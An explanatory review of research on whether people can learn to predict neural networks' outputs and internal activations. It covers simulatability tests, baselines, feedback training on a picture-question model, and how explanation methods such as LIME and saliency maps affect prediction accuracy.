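# Can people learn to predict what neural networks do and what happens inside them?

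## What it means to predict a model, and how it is measured

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as sorting photographs or answering questions in plain English, from examples. Researchers call a trained network a model. One way to test whether someone understands a model is to have them watch it for a while and then predict what it will do next.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, studied a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) that labeled photographs as husky or wolf. It had learned from a skewed set of photographs, so it sorted them by the background, snow or grass, instead of the animal. Someone who has noticed this can often use the background to predict which photographs the classifier will get wrong. A dog expert who hasn't noticed will expect the classifier to name the right animal, and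 so will fail to predict its mistakes.

The interest in such tests is partly practical. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) pointed out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. People who rely on such a system therefore need some idea of how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

### Why the code does not tell you

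A network consists of many small calculating parts called units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds the results, and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment. The number it passes on is its activation, which measures how strongly the unit responds to the input.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) includes the full calculation for a network small enough to fit on a page. The network's two inputs are −85 and −17, which go to three units. The first multiplies −85 by −2.42 and −17 by zero, then adds 0.84 to get 206.54. The second has different weights and gets 16.42. The third gets −112.91, but its activation is 0 because negative totals are replaced with zero. Three more units take these activations as inputs, and all output zero. A final sum turns those zeros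 into the answer "no".

Training set the −2.42 without anyone choosing it, by running through examples and adjusting every weight in whatever direction made the output a little less wrong. Programmers write the instructions to multiply, add and compare with zero, but those instructions look much the same whether the network sorts dogs or translates Finnish, and the difference lies in the weights. A large language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has all their weights, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

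Seeing a network's weights helps people predict its output only a little, even when the network is tiny. Slack and colleagues gave 1,000 people worksheets that led them through the arithmetic, and kept the data of the 930 who passed a check and reported a real effort. For the neural networks, 556 of the 930 (60%) reached the right output, where guessing would give 50%. The next question changed one input slightly and gave no room to redo the arithmetic. On that question 499 (54%) were right, which Slack and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing. With decision trees, which are flow charts of yes/no questions, the same people scored 77% on both tasks. Some needed more than half an hour for a neural network. Participants did not watch a network process a series of inputs and get a sense of how it tends to behave, so the study measured hand calculation rather than learning.

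### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Simulatability, a term used throughout this field, strictly means that a person can work through a model's calculations by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. No large network meets this standard. Lipton noted that a deep enough decision tree also fails, and may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

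Experimenters mostly use "simulatability" more loosely, to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs on inputs they have not seen it handle, whether by arithmetic or intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tests for it. In forward simulation, a person gets a new input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then must reason about a changed version of the input.

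Suppose you have eaten out with a friend for years. Forward simulation is guessing what she will order from a menu neither of you has seen. Counterfactual simulation is guessing whether she will keep her order when she has just asked for the fish and the waiter adds that it comes in a mushroom sauce.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task, people had to say what must change in the input for the model to give a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which later ran both forward and counterfactual tests on people, instead had participants predict the output for an input that was already edited, because collecting free-form edits from people is slow. This version is now the usual one.

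People make these guesses using a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves. A mental model has to let them predict what would happen if they changed something, such as the setting of a dial, but it doesn't have to match how the system works inside. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without knowing the thermodynamics.

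Knowing how a program works can even lead people to predict it wrongly. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) studied WordBot, a program that plays a word-guessing game and has access to a database listing Paris as the capital of France and the home of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Anyone who knew about the database would expect decent hints for "Paris", but WordBot gave "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues could describe the program accurately only after they had also studied records of its games.

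### Four things to predict

Studies differ in what they ask people to predict, and it matters a good deal when comparing their scores.

The exact output is usually the hardest thing to predict. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used a model that answers questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. They asked some participants to predict its exact answer and others to predict only whether it would be right. The second task is less specific, and a person can do well on it while doing badly on the first. For example, you may be sure that a model will miscount a crowd without knowing which wrong number it will give.

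A person can recognize a model's errors without understanding the model. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) sorted 32 human studies by whether they measured people's grasp of the true answer, the model's answer or the model's errors. They point out that in a yes/no task where participants can see the model's answer, judging whether it is wrong is the same as answering the question themselves. A doctor who spots a program's wrong diagnosis, for example, may be relying on knowledge of medicine rather than of the program. Careful studies therefore score people's predictions of the model's answer separately from their knowledge of the true answer. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a test of explanations for a bird classifier, a prediction counted as correct when the participant picked the same species as the classifier, whether or not that was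 the bird in the picture.

In every counterfactual test, the task is to predict how a change to the input affects the model's output. In a recent design from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the predictor sees a passage, a question about it, and the model's answer, and then has to predict the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The predictor does this once without an explanation of the original answer and once with it. Everything else stays the same, so any improvement is due to the explanation.

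Internal activity differs from the other prediction targets because users of a model never see it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) tested how well people predict activations inside an image network after seeing images that strongly activate the part in question. Chance accuracy in that task is 50%. A person could do well at it and still be unable to predict the whole network's output, which depends on very many such parts.

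### Why a raw score misleads

Popowski and colleagues remark that you could probably predict how a large language model will sort social media posts into political and non-political ones. They are surely right, and you could do it without ever having seen the model at work. You would read each post, decide for yourself whether it is political, and assume that the model agrees. Your predictions would be good even though you had learned nothing about the model.

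The film-review classifier that Hase and Bansal used was right on 80.93% of its test reviews. A person who can always tell a positive review from a negative one, but knows nothing about the classifier, could therefore predict its output on about 80% of ordinary reviews by giving the correct label each time. That score would look like impressive insight into a neural network. If the reviews were chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, the same person would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

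| Who is predicting | Model right on 80 of 100 | Model right on 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the true answers, nothing about the model | 80% | 50% |
| Knows the true answers and foresees half of the model's errors | 90% | 75% |
| Knows the model completely | 100% | 100% |

Researchers call this balancing by model correctness. It also widens the gap they are trying to measure. Predicting half the model's errors raises a person's score by 10 points on the ordinary test and by 25 on the balanced one.

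The arithmetic also applies to people who know the subject imperfectly. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of the test items, and the person knows the true answer on a share *t* of them, independently of where the model goes wrong. With two possible answers, the person and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected score is *at* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*). When *a* = 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 for any *t*, so knowing the subject doesn't improve it.

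A person's errors may not be independent of the model's. An ambiguous sentence may mislead both, and then the person matches the model's error without having foreseen it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this on a large scale using language models in place of human participants. These stand-ins got a description of the task and the names of the categories, but no information about the model they were predicting. The tests were balanced so that always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets the stand-ins scored above 0.7, which is possible only if they matched at least 40% of the model's errors. The study tested only fairly small language models, not people. People may share fewer or more of a classifier's mistakes, but there is no reason to assume that they share none.

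Even a balanced test needs a baseline, the score people reach on the same items without the help being tested. Colin and colleagues balanced their husky and wolf photographs and had one group learn only from examples of the classifier's answers, five at a time. That group scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% in three rounds. If an explanation brought people to 65% in the last round, they would score well above chance but only about two points above the baseline.

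Simple rules are also useful baselines. When people had to predict whether the picture-answering model would be right, always guessing that it would be scored 58.29%, and participants with no experience of the model scored 62.66%. When they had to predict its exact answer, always guessing "no", its most common answer, scored 13.4%, and guessing its most common answer to each particular question scored 31.43%. Inexperienced participants scored 21.27%, worse than the second rule, which ignores the picture, but they had no way to know which of the 1,000 answers the model favoured. In counterfactual tests, a simple rule is to always guess that the model's output won't change. Both Slack and colleagues and Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that this rule would be right half the time.

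### Practice, explanations and expertise

A person's predictions might improve through practice with feedback, where the person predicts, immediately finds out what the model did, and tries again. They might also improve because the person is given an explanation, which is any information meant to show why the model gave an output, such as highlighted words or a heat map over an image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues varied feedback and explanations separately, but many studies do not.

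General expertise in the technology may also help people predict a model, but the evidence is thin. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper on the same model for answering questions about pictures, reports that a researcher who worked on such models predicted its failures with 80% accuracy in a short test without feedback, while a researcher from elsewhere in computer vision got 60%. This fits the idea that familiarity with a particular kind of model matters more than knowing the field, but with only one person in each category, the difference could be chance. In a study of 89 players by Gero and colleagues, familiarity with machine learning or with coding did not predict who won more often at WordBot's game. Winning is only loosely related to predicting what WordBot will do, though the winners did have a more accurate picture of its abilities.

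Whether people can learn to predict neural networks involves three questions, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the others. The question about learning is whether practice or explanations lift people above the proper baseline. Low scores from beginners can't answer it, because beginners have had too little time to learn. Colin and colleagues' participants spent roughly five to eight minutes on the whole task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants averaged about ten minutes when predicting failures and 24 when predicting exact answers.

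Transfer means using what someone learned about one model to predict a different one. Someone may discover that the husky classifier relies on the background, but a network trained on other photographs may rely on something else. Scale is the question of whether any of this skill survives when the model is more capable than the person predicting it. Anyone can check whether a photo shows a husky, but a current language model can produce a proof that the person overseeing it could not have written. That person doesn't know the correct answer when predicting what the model will do, and may have no quick way to check the prediction afterwards.

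## Learning one model's habits from fifty examples

The best evidence that practice helps comes from a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of Vicki, their nickname for a model that answers questions about pictures. People who practiced on fifty photographs, and were told after each one what Vicki had done, predicted its behavior on fifty new photographs much better than people who got no feedback. It is less clear how much they had to understand about Vicki to do this.

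Vicki was a good model to practice on because its mistakes followed patterns. When asked the color of something small, such as a soda can, Vicki often answered with the dominant color of the photograph, and it could give the same answer when there was no can. Many answers depended only on the first few words of the question. "What color" questions were very likely to get "white", a bias that came from the training data. People need some examples to notice habits like these, but they don't need to know how a network works.

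### How the training worked

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test, all with the same question. The study used seven questions, including "What time is it?", "Is it raining?", "How many people are there?" and "What color is the umbrella?"

Some participants predicted only whether Vicki would be right, while others picked its exact answer from its list of possible answers. During practice, the people who got feedback saw the outcome and a running score as soon as they responded. In the test they got no feedback, and a higher score earned a larger bonus.

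The two tasks also used different photographs. Each question matched its photograph when people predicted success or failure, but the photographs were chosen at random when they predicted exact answers. Earlier research had found that about 79% of such random pairings make no sense. Someone might have to predict what color Vicki would give for the umbrella in a photograph of a kitchen with no umbrella. An advantage of such questions is that they have no true answer, so people can't score well just by answering them themselves and assuming that the model agrees.

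| | Will it be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "correct" | 58.29% | n/a |
| Always give the model's most common answer, "no" | n/a | 13.4% |
| Give its most common answer to that question | n/a | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People after feedback training | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 points on the first task and 29.84 on the second. People started much lower on the second task, so they had more room to improve.

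### What did they learn?

Each person saw only one question, so some of the gain may come from learning Vicki's most common answer to it. Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. A participant could notice this within a few photographs, predict "no" for the rest, and do well.

Always guessing the model's favorite answer, without looking at the picture, is right 31.43% of the time. A person who started at 21.27% and learned only that answer would gain about 10 points, a third of the actual improvement. To gain the other 20 points, people had to give different answers to different photographs, and those answers had to match the model's.

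Even so, they may not have needed much insight into the model. Vicki answered "What time is it?" with phrases like "daytime", not clock times. Someone who knows that can predict the answer by checking whether the photograph shows day or night. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that feedback did help people narrow down the answers in this way. They also report that people connected visual patterns with particular answers, and realized that Vicki counted people badly and relied on the rough layout of the scene, which is closer to real knowledge of the model.

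The scores don't separate these two kinds of learning. A test could give untrained people a short list of the model's usual answers to their question, show them the pictures, and measure how close they get to 51%. The study had no such group. I suspect they would get a good part of the way there on questions like the one about time, and less far on the one about the umbrella that isn't there.

The result for success and failure is harder to interpret, because 58.29% is a weak baseline for someone who sees only one question. Suppose, using invented figures, that Vicki were right 85% of the time on four of the questions and 23% of the time on the other three. Always guessing "correct" would then score about 58% overall. People who learned during practice whether Vicki usually got their question right, and then gave the same prediction fifty times, would average about 82%. The real spread may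 be much smaller, but the example shows that people could beat 58.29% comfortably without being able to tell one photograph from another. The exact-answer task is stronger evidence because it has a baseline for each question.

Each person in the study also saw the same question throughout. Fifty rounds of predicting Vicki's answers to "Is it raining?" may be little help in predicting its answer to "What room is this?"

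### Explanations added nothing measurable

Some participants also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Confidence bars showed how strongly the model favored each of its top five answers, without naming them. Attention maps highlighted the image regions and question words that the model weighted most heavily. Grad-CAM heat maps showed which image regions contributed to the model's top answer.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried explanations with feedback, explanations without feedback, and explanations during practice only. None of these made a statistically significant difference on either task. When the researchers piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. But the groups were fairly small, with 280 people spread over seven questions, two tasks and several combinations of help, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

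The confidence bars may have failed because they contained little useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained programs to predict Vicki's failures. A simple cutoff on the model's confidence in its top answer scored 60%, and a small neural network given the top five confidence values scored 61.43%. Both barely beat always guessing "correct". A similar network given all 1,000 output probabilities reached 81%, so the full output did contain useful information, but nobody could take in that many numbers at a glance.

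A network that combined the question with ordinary image features scored 65%, and one that combined it with Grad-CAM heat maps scored 73.14%. The maps seem to hold some information about failures that people didn't manage to use. The networks learned from two thirds of a large dataset, while the participants learned from fifty examples, so the scores don't show whether people or machines are better at the task.

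Later work on models that answer questions about pictures suggests why attention maps can mislead. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people who saw the maps again predicted whether the model would be right no better than people who saw only the picture and the question. They tended to expect a right answer whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the picture, but a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), however, groups given explanations predicted better than a control group and improved more steadily from trial to trial, though the benefit was statistically significant only on questions that the system got wrong.

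### A classifier that people barely learned to predict

Practice doesn't always work this well. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) report in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* that people in their group's 2019 experiment did not learn to predict an image classifier over a series of trials. For the new study, they recruited 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as related to baseball. Most of the non-baseball photographs showed other sports. Participants made 60 predictions in three blocks of 20 and saw the classifier's label after each prediction.

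The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images in every block, so a person who always expected it to be right would score 14. The group that had only feedback scored 12.0, then 13.4, then 12.8, so after 60 examples it was still doing worse than if it had never predicted an error.

They may still have known something about the classifier. Someone who knows that it errs on six images in 20, but picks the six at random, would score 11.6 on average, and the feedback group ended about one image above that. Predicting errors helps only if you can pick out the right images, and most of these participants couldn't. One wrote that the only thing that changed during the experiment "was my confusion". Some of the better performers formed a theory, for example that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

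The choice of images probably explains much of the contrast with Vicki, whose habits were much easier to spot. Half the photographs in each block showed baseball, and the six errors consisted of three missed baseball pictures and three false alarms, so people could not exploit a general bias toward either answer. They had to work out which visual details caused the errors, with only six per block to learn from.

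In the second and third blocks, the other half of the participants also saw four images beneath each photograph. These were its nearest neighbors, the images most similar to it according to the features the network had extracted. This group scored 12.3 in the first block, without the extra images, and then 13.9 and 14.3. Its final score was clearly better than the other group's 12.8, but only just above the 14 that anyone could get by trusting the classifier every time.

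People could still see the neighbors while making their predictions, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean they had learned something they could use later. They did better when more of the neighbors matched the label the classifier was about to give, which suggests that they partly followed the neighbors. The help also lowered participants' accuracy when they judged for themselves whether a picture was about baseball, from 98.9% to about 93%.

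### Six weeks of ordinary use

Both experiments were short and had no second session. Chess grandmasters who trained on the moves of the program AlphaZero are a separate case, covered later.

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed people for much longer, though it studied a statistical system rather than a neural network and did not score predictions. The system used signals from managers' computers, such as typing and the sound of talking, to estimate whether each manager could be interrupted. A screen outside each manager's office showed the estimate on a scale from red to green. Over six weeks, the researchers repeatedly interviewed eight office workers with no technical background about how they thought the system worked.

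The workers got better at ruling out things the system didn't use. They named about two correct inputs both at the start and at the end, but fewer wrong ones at the end. Their reasons were not always good. One person dismissed cameras as "too Big Brother", and the system did not in fact use them. Another wrongly ruled out sound because the display hadn't changed after she talked with her manager.

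The workers' overall idea of how the system worked hardly changed. One worker believed throughout that the manager set the color by hand from inside the office. When the display showed red while the manager was free, the worker assumed the manager had forgotten to update it. Half of the workers' displays also listed the signals behind the current estimate, but this made no significant difference to their beliefs. The workers mostly forgot newly learned signals by the following week.

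The office workers didn't practice during their six weeks, so their results don't show that six weeks of practice achieves less than ten minutes with Vicki. They glanced at a screen when they happened to walk past, and they recorded no predictions about what it would show. No one told them when their theory was wrong, so they could keep a wrong theory for a long time.

Chatbot users also see what a model writes but rarely find out whether their impression of it is right. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people predict a chatbot's traits, such as empathy or flattery, from its written instructions, and then judge those traits after a timed conversation. People who also saw a display based on the model's internal activations did better at both than people who had only the chat. But the study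 tested the display and did not train anyone through repeated predictions.

### Feedback training on language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the Vicki experiment with a language model by having people predict its answer and then see the real one over many rounds, though a few have come close.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used written descriptions to teach people the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old language model. Twenty participants read multiple-choice exam questions and decided whether they would use the AI for each one. After the lesson, 18 of them were better at anticipating where it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But there was no comparison group without the lesson, and the questions were the same before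 and after, so some of the improvement could come from seeing them twice. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after a pilot with online workers went badly.

Such lessons can make people's predictions worse on some subjects. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people applied some descriptions to questions they didn't clearly fit. Feedback on each question might have corrected this, because people who wrongly expected the model to fail would have seen it succeed.

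This kind of feedback teaches people to recognize a language model's writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which was which. People who learned the answer after each pair became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. The task is easier than predicting what a model will write, because people can compare two finished texts, but those given feedback improved after fewer than twenty pairs without being told what to look for.

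People can also learn how far to trust a model, which is a cruder skill than predicting its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept a consistently accurate model's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's advice 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they accepted the accurate model's advice 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48%.

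## Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

Explanations made no measurable difference to how well people predicted Vicki, but Vicki could give 1,000 different answers. Most other tests use classifiers with only two possible answers, which should be easier to learn, and their results are somewhat better. Explanations of single decisions usually help people a little or not at all. The largest gains come when a classifier follows one simple pattern that every explanation shows.

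Hase and Bansal ran the most carefully controlled of the early tests. Besides their film-review classifier, they used a small network that took details such as a person's age and education and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, then excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with the other classifier and a different kind of explanation, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

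### Isolating the effect of an explanation

LIME, one of the methods in the study, displays an estimate of the network's output, so people who see it while predicting that output can copy it. To prevent this in their forward test, Hase and Bansal showed people explanations for one set of examples and asked them to predict the network's outputs for another.

In a later experiment, reported in *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had people predict how a program would classify forests from measurements such as elevation. Colored bars showed how strongly each measurement pushed the program toward one answer or the other. People who trained with the bars scored 94.7% while they could see them and 56.6% when they couldn't. People who never saw any bars scored 58.0%. The first group had learned to add up the bars, which they couldn't do without seeing them.

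As a baseline, Hase and Bansal also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations. They balanced the test items so that the network was right on half of them. They made people answer every item, because if people can skip items, an explanation that applies to only a few easy cases looks more useful than it is.

The forward test had four phases:

1. People studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the network's answer.
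2. They predicted the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, people predicted the network's output for an edited input. They went through the items twice, first without explanations and then with an explanation of the network's answer to the original input. Both times, they could see the network's answer to the original and the correct answer. In both tests, the estimated effect of the explanations is the change from the first round of predictions to the second.

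Colin and colleagues object to the fixed order, in which everyone saw the material first without explanations and then with them. People may do better the second time just from practice, which would make explanations look more helpful than they are, although tiredness could have the opposite effect.

### Four kinds of explanation and a mixture

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The participants saw the five words or details that counted most in this formula, and the weight of each.

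Anchor looks for a short rule such that the output nearly always stays the same when the input meets it. For a film review, the rule might be that the review contains a certain word. As long as the word stays, other changes will probably not alter the network's answer.

The prototype method changes the network. The network stores a set of typical examples and gives each new input the category of the stored example it most resembles, as measured by the network's internal activity. The explanation is that example, along with the words or details that mattered most for the match. People in these groups were therefore predicting a slightly different network, though its accuracy was about the same.

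A decision-boundary explanation finds an input that is similar to the original but gets the opposite answer from the network. It then shows the edits that turn the original into the new input, with the network's score after each edit. A fifth kind of explanation, the composite, combines the other four.

### Two clear gains in twenty comparisons

Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted the film-review network's output 62.67% of the time and the income network's output 70.74% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Each prediction is counted twice, once by subject and once by type of test.

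| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
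| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the income network (p = .014, so a change this large would occur about 1.4% of the time if LIME had no effect), and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test (p = .032). Even these estimates are imprecise, since the true gain from LIME could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points.

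With twenty comparisons, about one should fall below p = .05 by chance even if no explanation had any effect. A standard correction for the ten comparisons by subject, or for the ten by type of test, would require p below .005. Neither result meets that threshold, so both are tentative and need follow-up tests.

A later study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues gives some support to LIME's lead. It also used income records and LIME, with 335 people spread over three subject areas. People who had never seen explanations scored 68.4%, while those who had trained with LIME's weights and were tested without them scored 79.7%. The gap of 11.3 points is almost the same as in the earlier study, but it is again uncertain, because only about one participant in seven was in the group without explanations and the difference was not statistically significant. The income program was also a collection of decision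 trees, not a neural network.

The same study included one small neural network, which judged wine quality from five measurements. People without explanations scored 61.3%. People who had trained with bars showing how much each measurement mattered, but not in which direction, scored 69.1% after the bars were removed, a statistically significant difference.

LIME helped people predict the classifier much less with film reviews than with income records. One likely reason is that every income record has the same few fields, so a person who learns that education matters a lot can use that on the next record. Two film reviews may share hardly any of the words that influence the classifier.

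### How explanations failed on a "bittersweet" film

One item from the counterfactual test shows why an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network classified this sentence as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." A program then swapped three words to make "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and people had to predict whether the network's answer would change. The answer changed to negative. After seeing explanations, people predicted this correctly 7 times out of 13, and no explanation method raised accuracy on it.

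Anchor's rule was that the answer will probably stay positive as long as the sentence contains the word "bittersweet." The edit removed that word, and the rule doesn't cover sentences without it, so the rule gave people no basis for a prediction.

LIME listed five words, including all three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04. Its formula started at 0.91 before adding any word weights. Anyone relying on these numbers would conclude that no single word mattered much and that the answer would stay positive. LIME's simple formula did not capture whatever the network was responding to.

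The decision-boundary explanation showed people a different negative sentence, about a "sappy" film that was "simple in link but unique with human events". To use it, people had to decide whether the test sentence resembled this one in the ways that affected the network's prediction, but they weren't told which ways those were. The prototype was a review of another film, with no words marked as important.

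Explanations worked better when the edit didn't change the important words. The network classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights. The edited version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with the similar "bothers". People who saw LIME or prototype explanations gave five right answers out of six, up from three of six before they saw them.

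Automatic word swaps produced these edited examples, which contain phrases no reviewer would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". This makes the test harder, because people's feel for ordinary film reviews helps little with such text.

### Ratings are a poor guide

People can rate an explanation highly even when it barely helps them predict the network. Hase and Bansal had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 by how well they showed the reason for the network's answer. The composite explanation got some of the best ratings. On income records, it averaged 5.10 but improved prediction accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

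They also checked whether people who rated an explanation highly then predicted the edited version correctly. Each extra rating point went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. The study found no sign that ratings tracked usefulness, but it doesn't rule this out, because both ranges include a gain of five points for each step on the seven-point scale, which would be worth having.

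### Editing the input and watching the output change

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let people test their hunches about a classifier by editing its inputs, which they can't do when they study sixteen fixed examples. The 173 participants worked with classifiers trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people get right only about 60% of the time. For each review, a participant guessed the classifier's answer and then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer. The new confidence appeared a few seconds after each edit. In 90 minutes, participants worked through 30 reviews and saw the classifier's response to about 225 versions of them.

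During the 20 training reviews, some groups also saw highlights on the words that supposedly mattered most. After every two training reviews came one test review without highlights, for a total of ten.

Most groups worked with BERT, a Google language network that classified 89.8% of the reviews correctly. Some saw highlights from LIME and others from integrated gradients, which adds up each word's effect on the output as the input moves gradually from a neutral starting point to the full text.

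The remaining groups got help from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 more hotel reviews and fitted a linear model to its predictions. The linear model gives each word the same weight in every context, and its predictions matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlights based on these weights. Another saw the highlights and a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the strongest weights toward "genuine" and the 20 with the strongest toward "fake".

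| Help during training | Correct guesses of BERT's answer | Test reviews on which people reversed BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated-gradient highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation made people significantly better at guessing BERT's answer, and all the groups did only slightly better than chance. People may not have been using any knowledge of BERT. A person who spots fake reviews 60% of the time and assumes that BERT agrees would match BERT about 58% of the time. But the scores cover all 30 reviews, including the earliest guesses, so people could have improved somewhat later on without the scores showing it.

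People did learn to manipulate BERT. Those who had trained with the cue words reversed its answer on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for those who had no help. People given only the imitation's highlights reversed it on 21.3%, which was not clearly better than no help.

This suggests that people learn more from patterns that hold across many inputs than from explanations of single cases. LIME's highlights apply to one review, while a list of cue words also applies to the next. People paid attention to LIME's highlights, and the first word they replaced in a review was among the most highlighted fifth 67% of the time, but the highlights didn't help them reverse more of the classifier's answers. The list had an advantage, though, because people had seen it again within the last two reviews, and nobody tested whether they would remember it the next day.

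The group with the list was no better than the others at guessing BERT's answer. A person can edit a review knowing only a few words that push BERT toward "fake", but to predict the answer they have to weigh those words against everything else in the review. Even a linear model, which only adds up word weights, was too hard to predict this way. People who had seen the weights scored 54.5%, and people who hadn't scored 53.1%.

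### Heat maps on photographs

The usual explanation for a photograph's classification is a heat map, also called a saliency map. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw heat maps for these examples. Those who saw heat maps scored 60.7%, and the others scored 55.1% (p = .045).

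Always guessing that the network would report the animal would have scored 71%, better than either group, because the network reported it in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. The examples hinted at this, since the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12. Participants seem to have relied instead on whether they could see the animal themselves. They predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses.

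The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% of those named by people without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this could mislead people, because a map can't mark a property of the whole picture, such as its brightness or contrast. They recommend adding explanations of how the network behaves in general.

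Experience with machine learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with such experience. Participants saw a photograph, a network's answer about whether it contained a bus or train, and a copy with a large blurred patch. They predicted whether the network would change its answer for the blurred copy. Without heat maps they scored 56.9%, and with standard heat maps they scored between 58% and 65%. The researchers also drew artificial maps by a simple rule meant to reveal the network's behavior, and people who could see these throughout scored 68.1%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only about six people in each group, the study could have missed a large effect.

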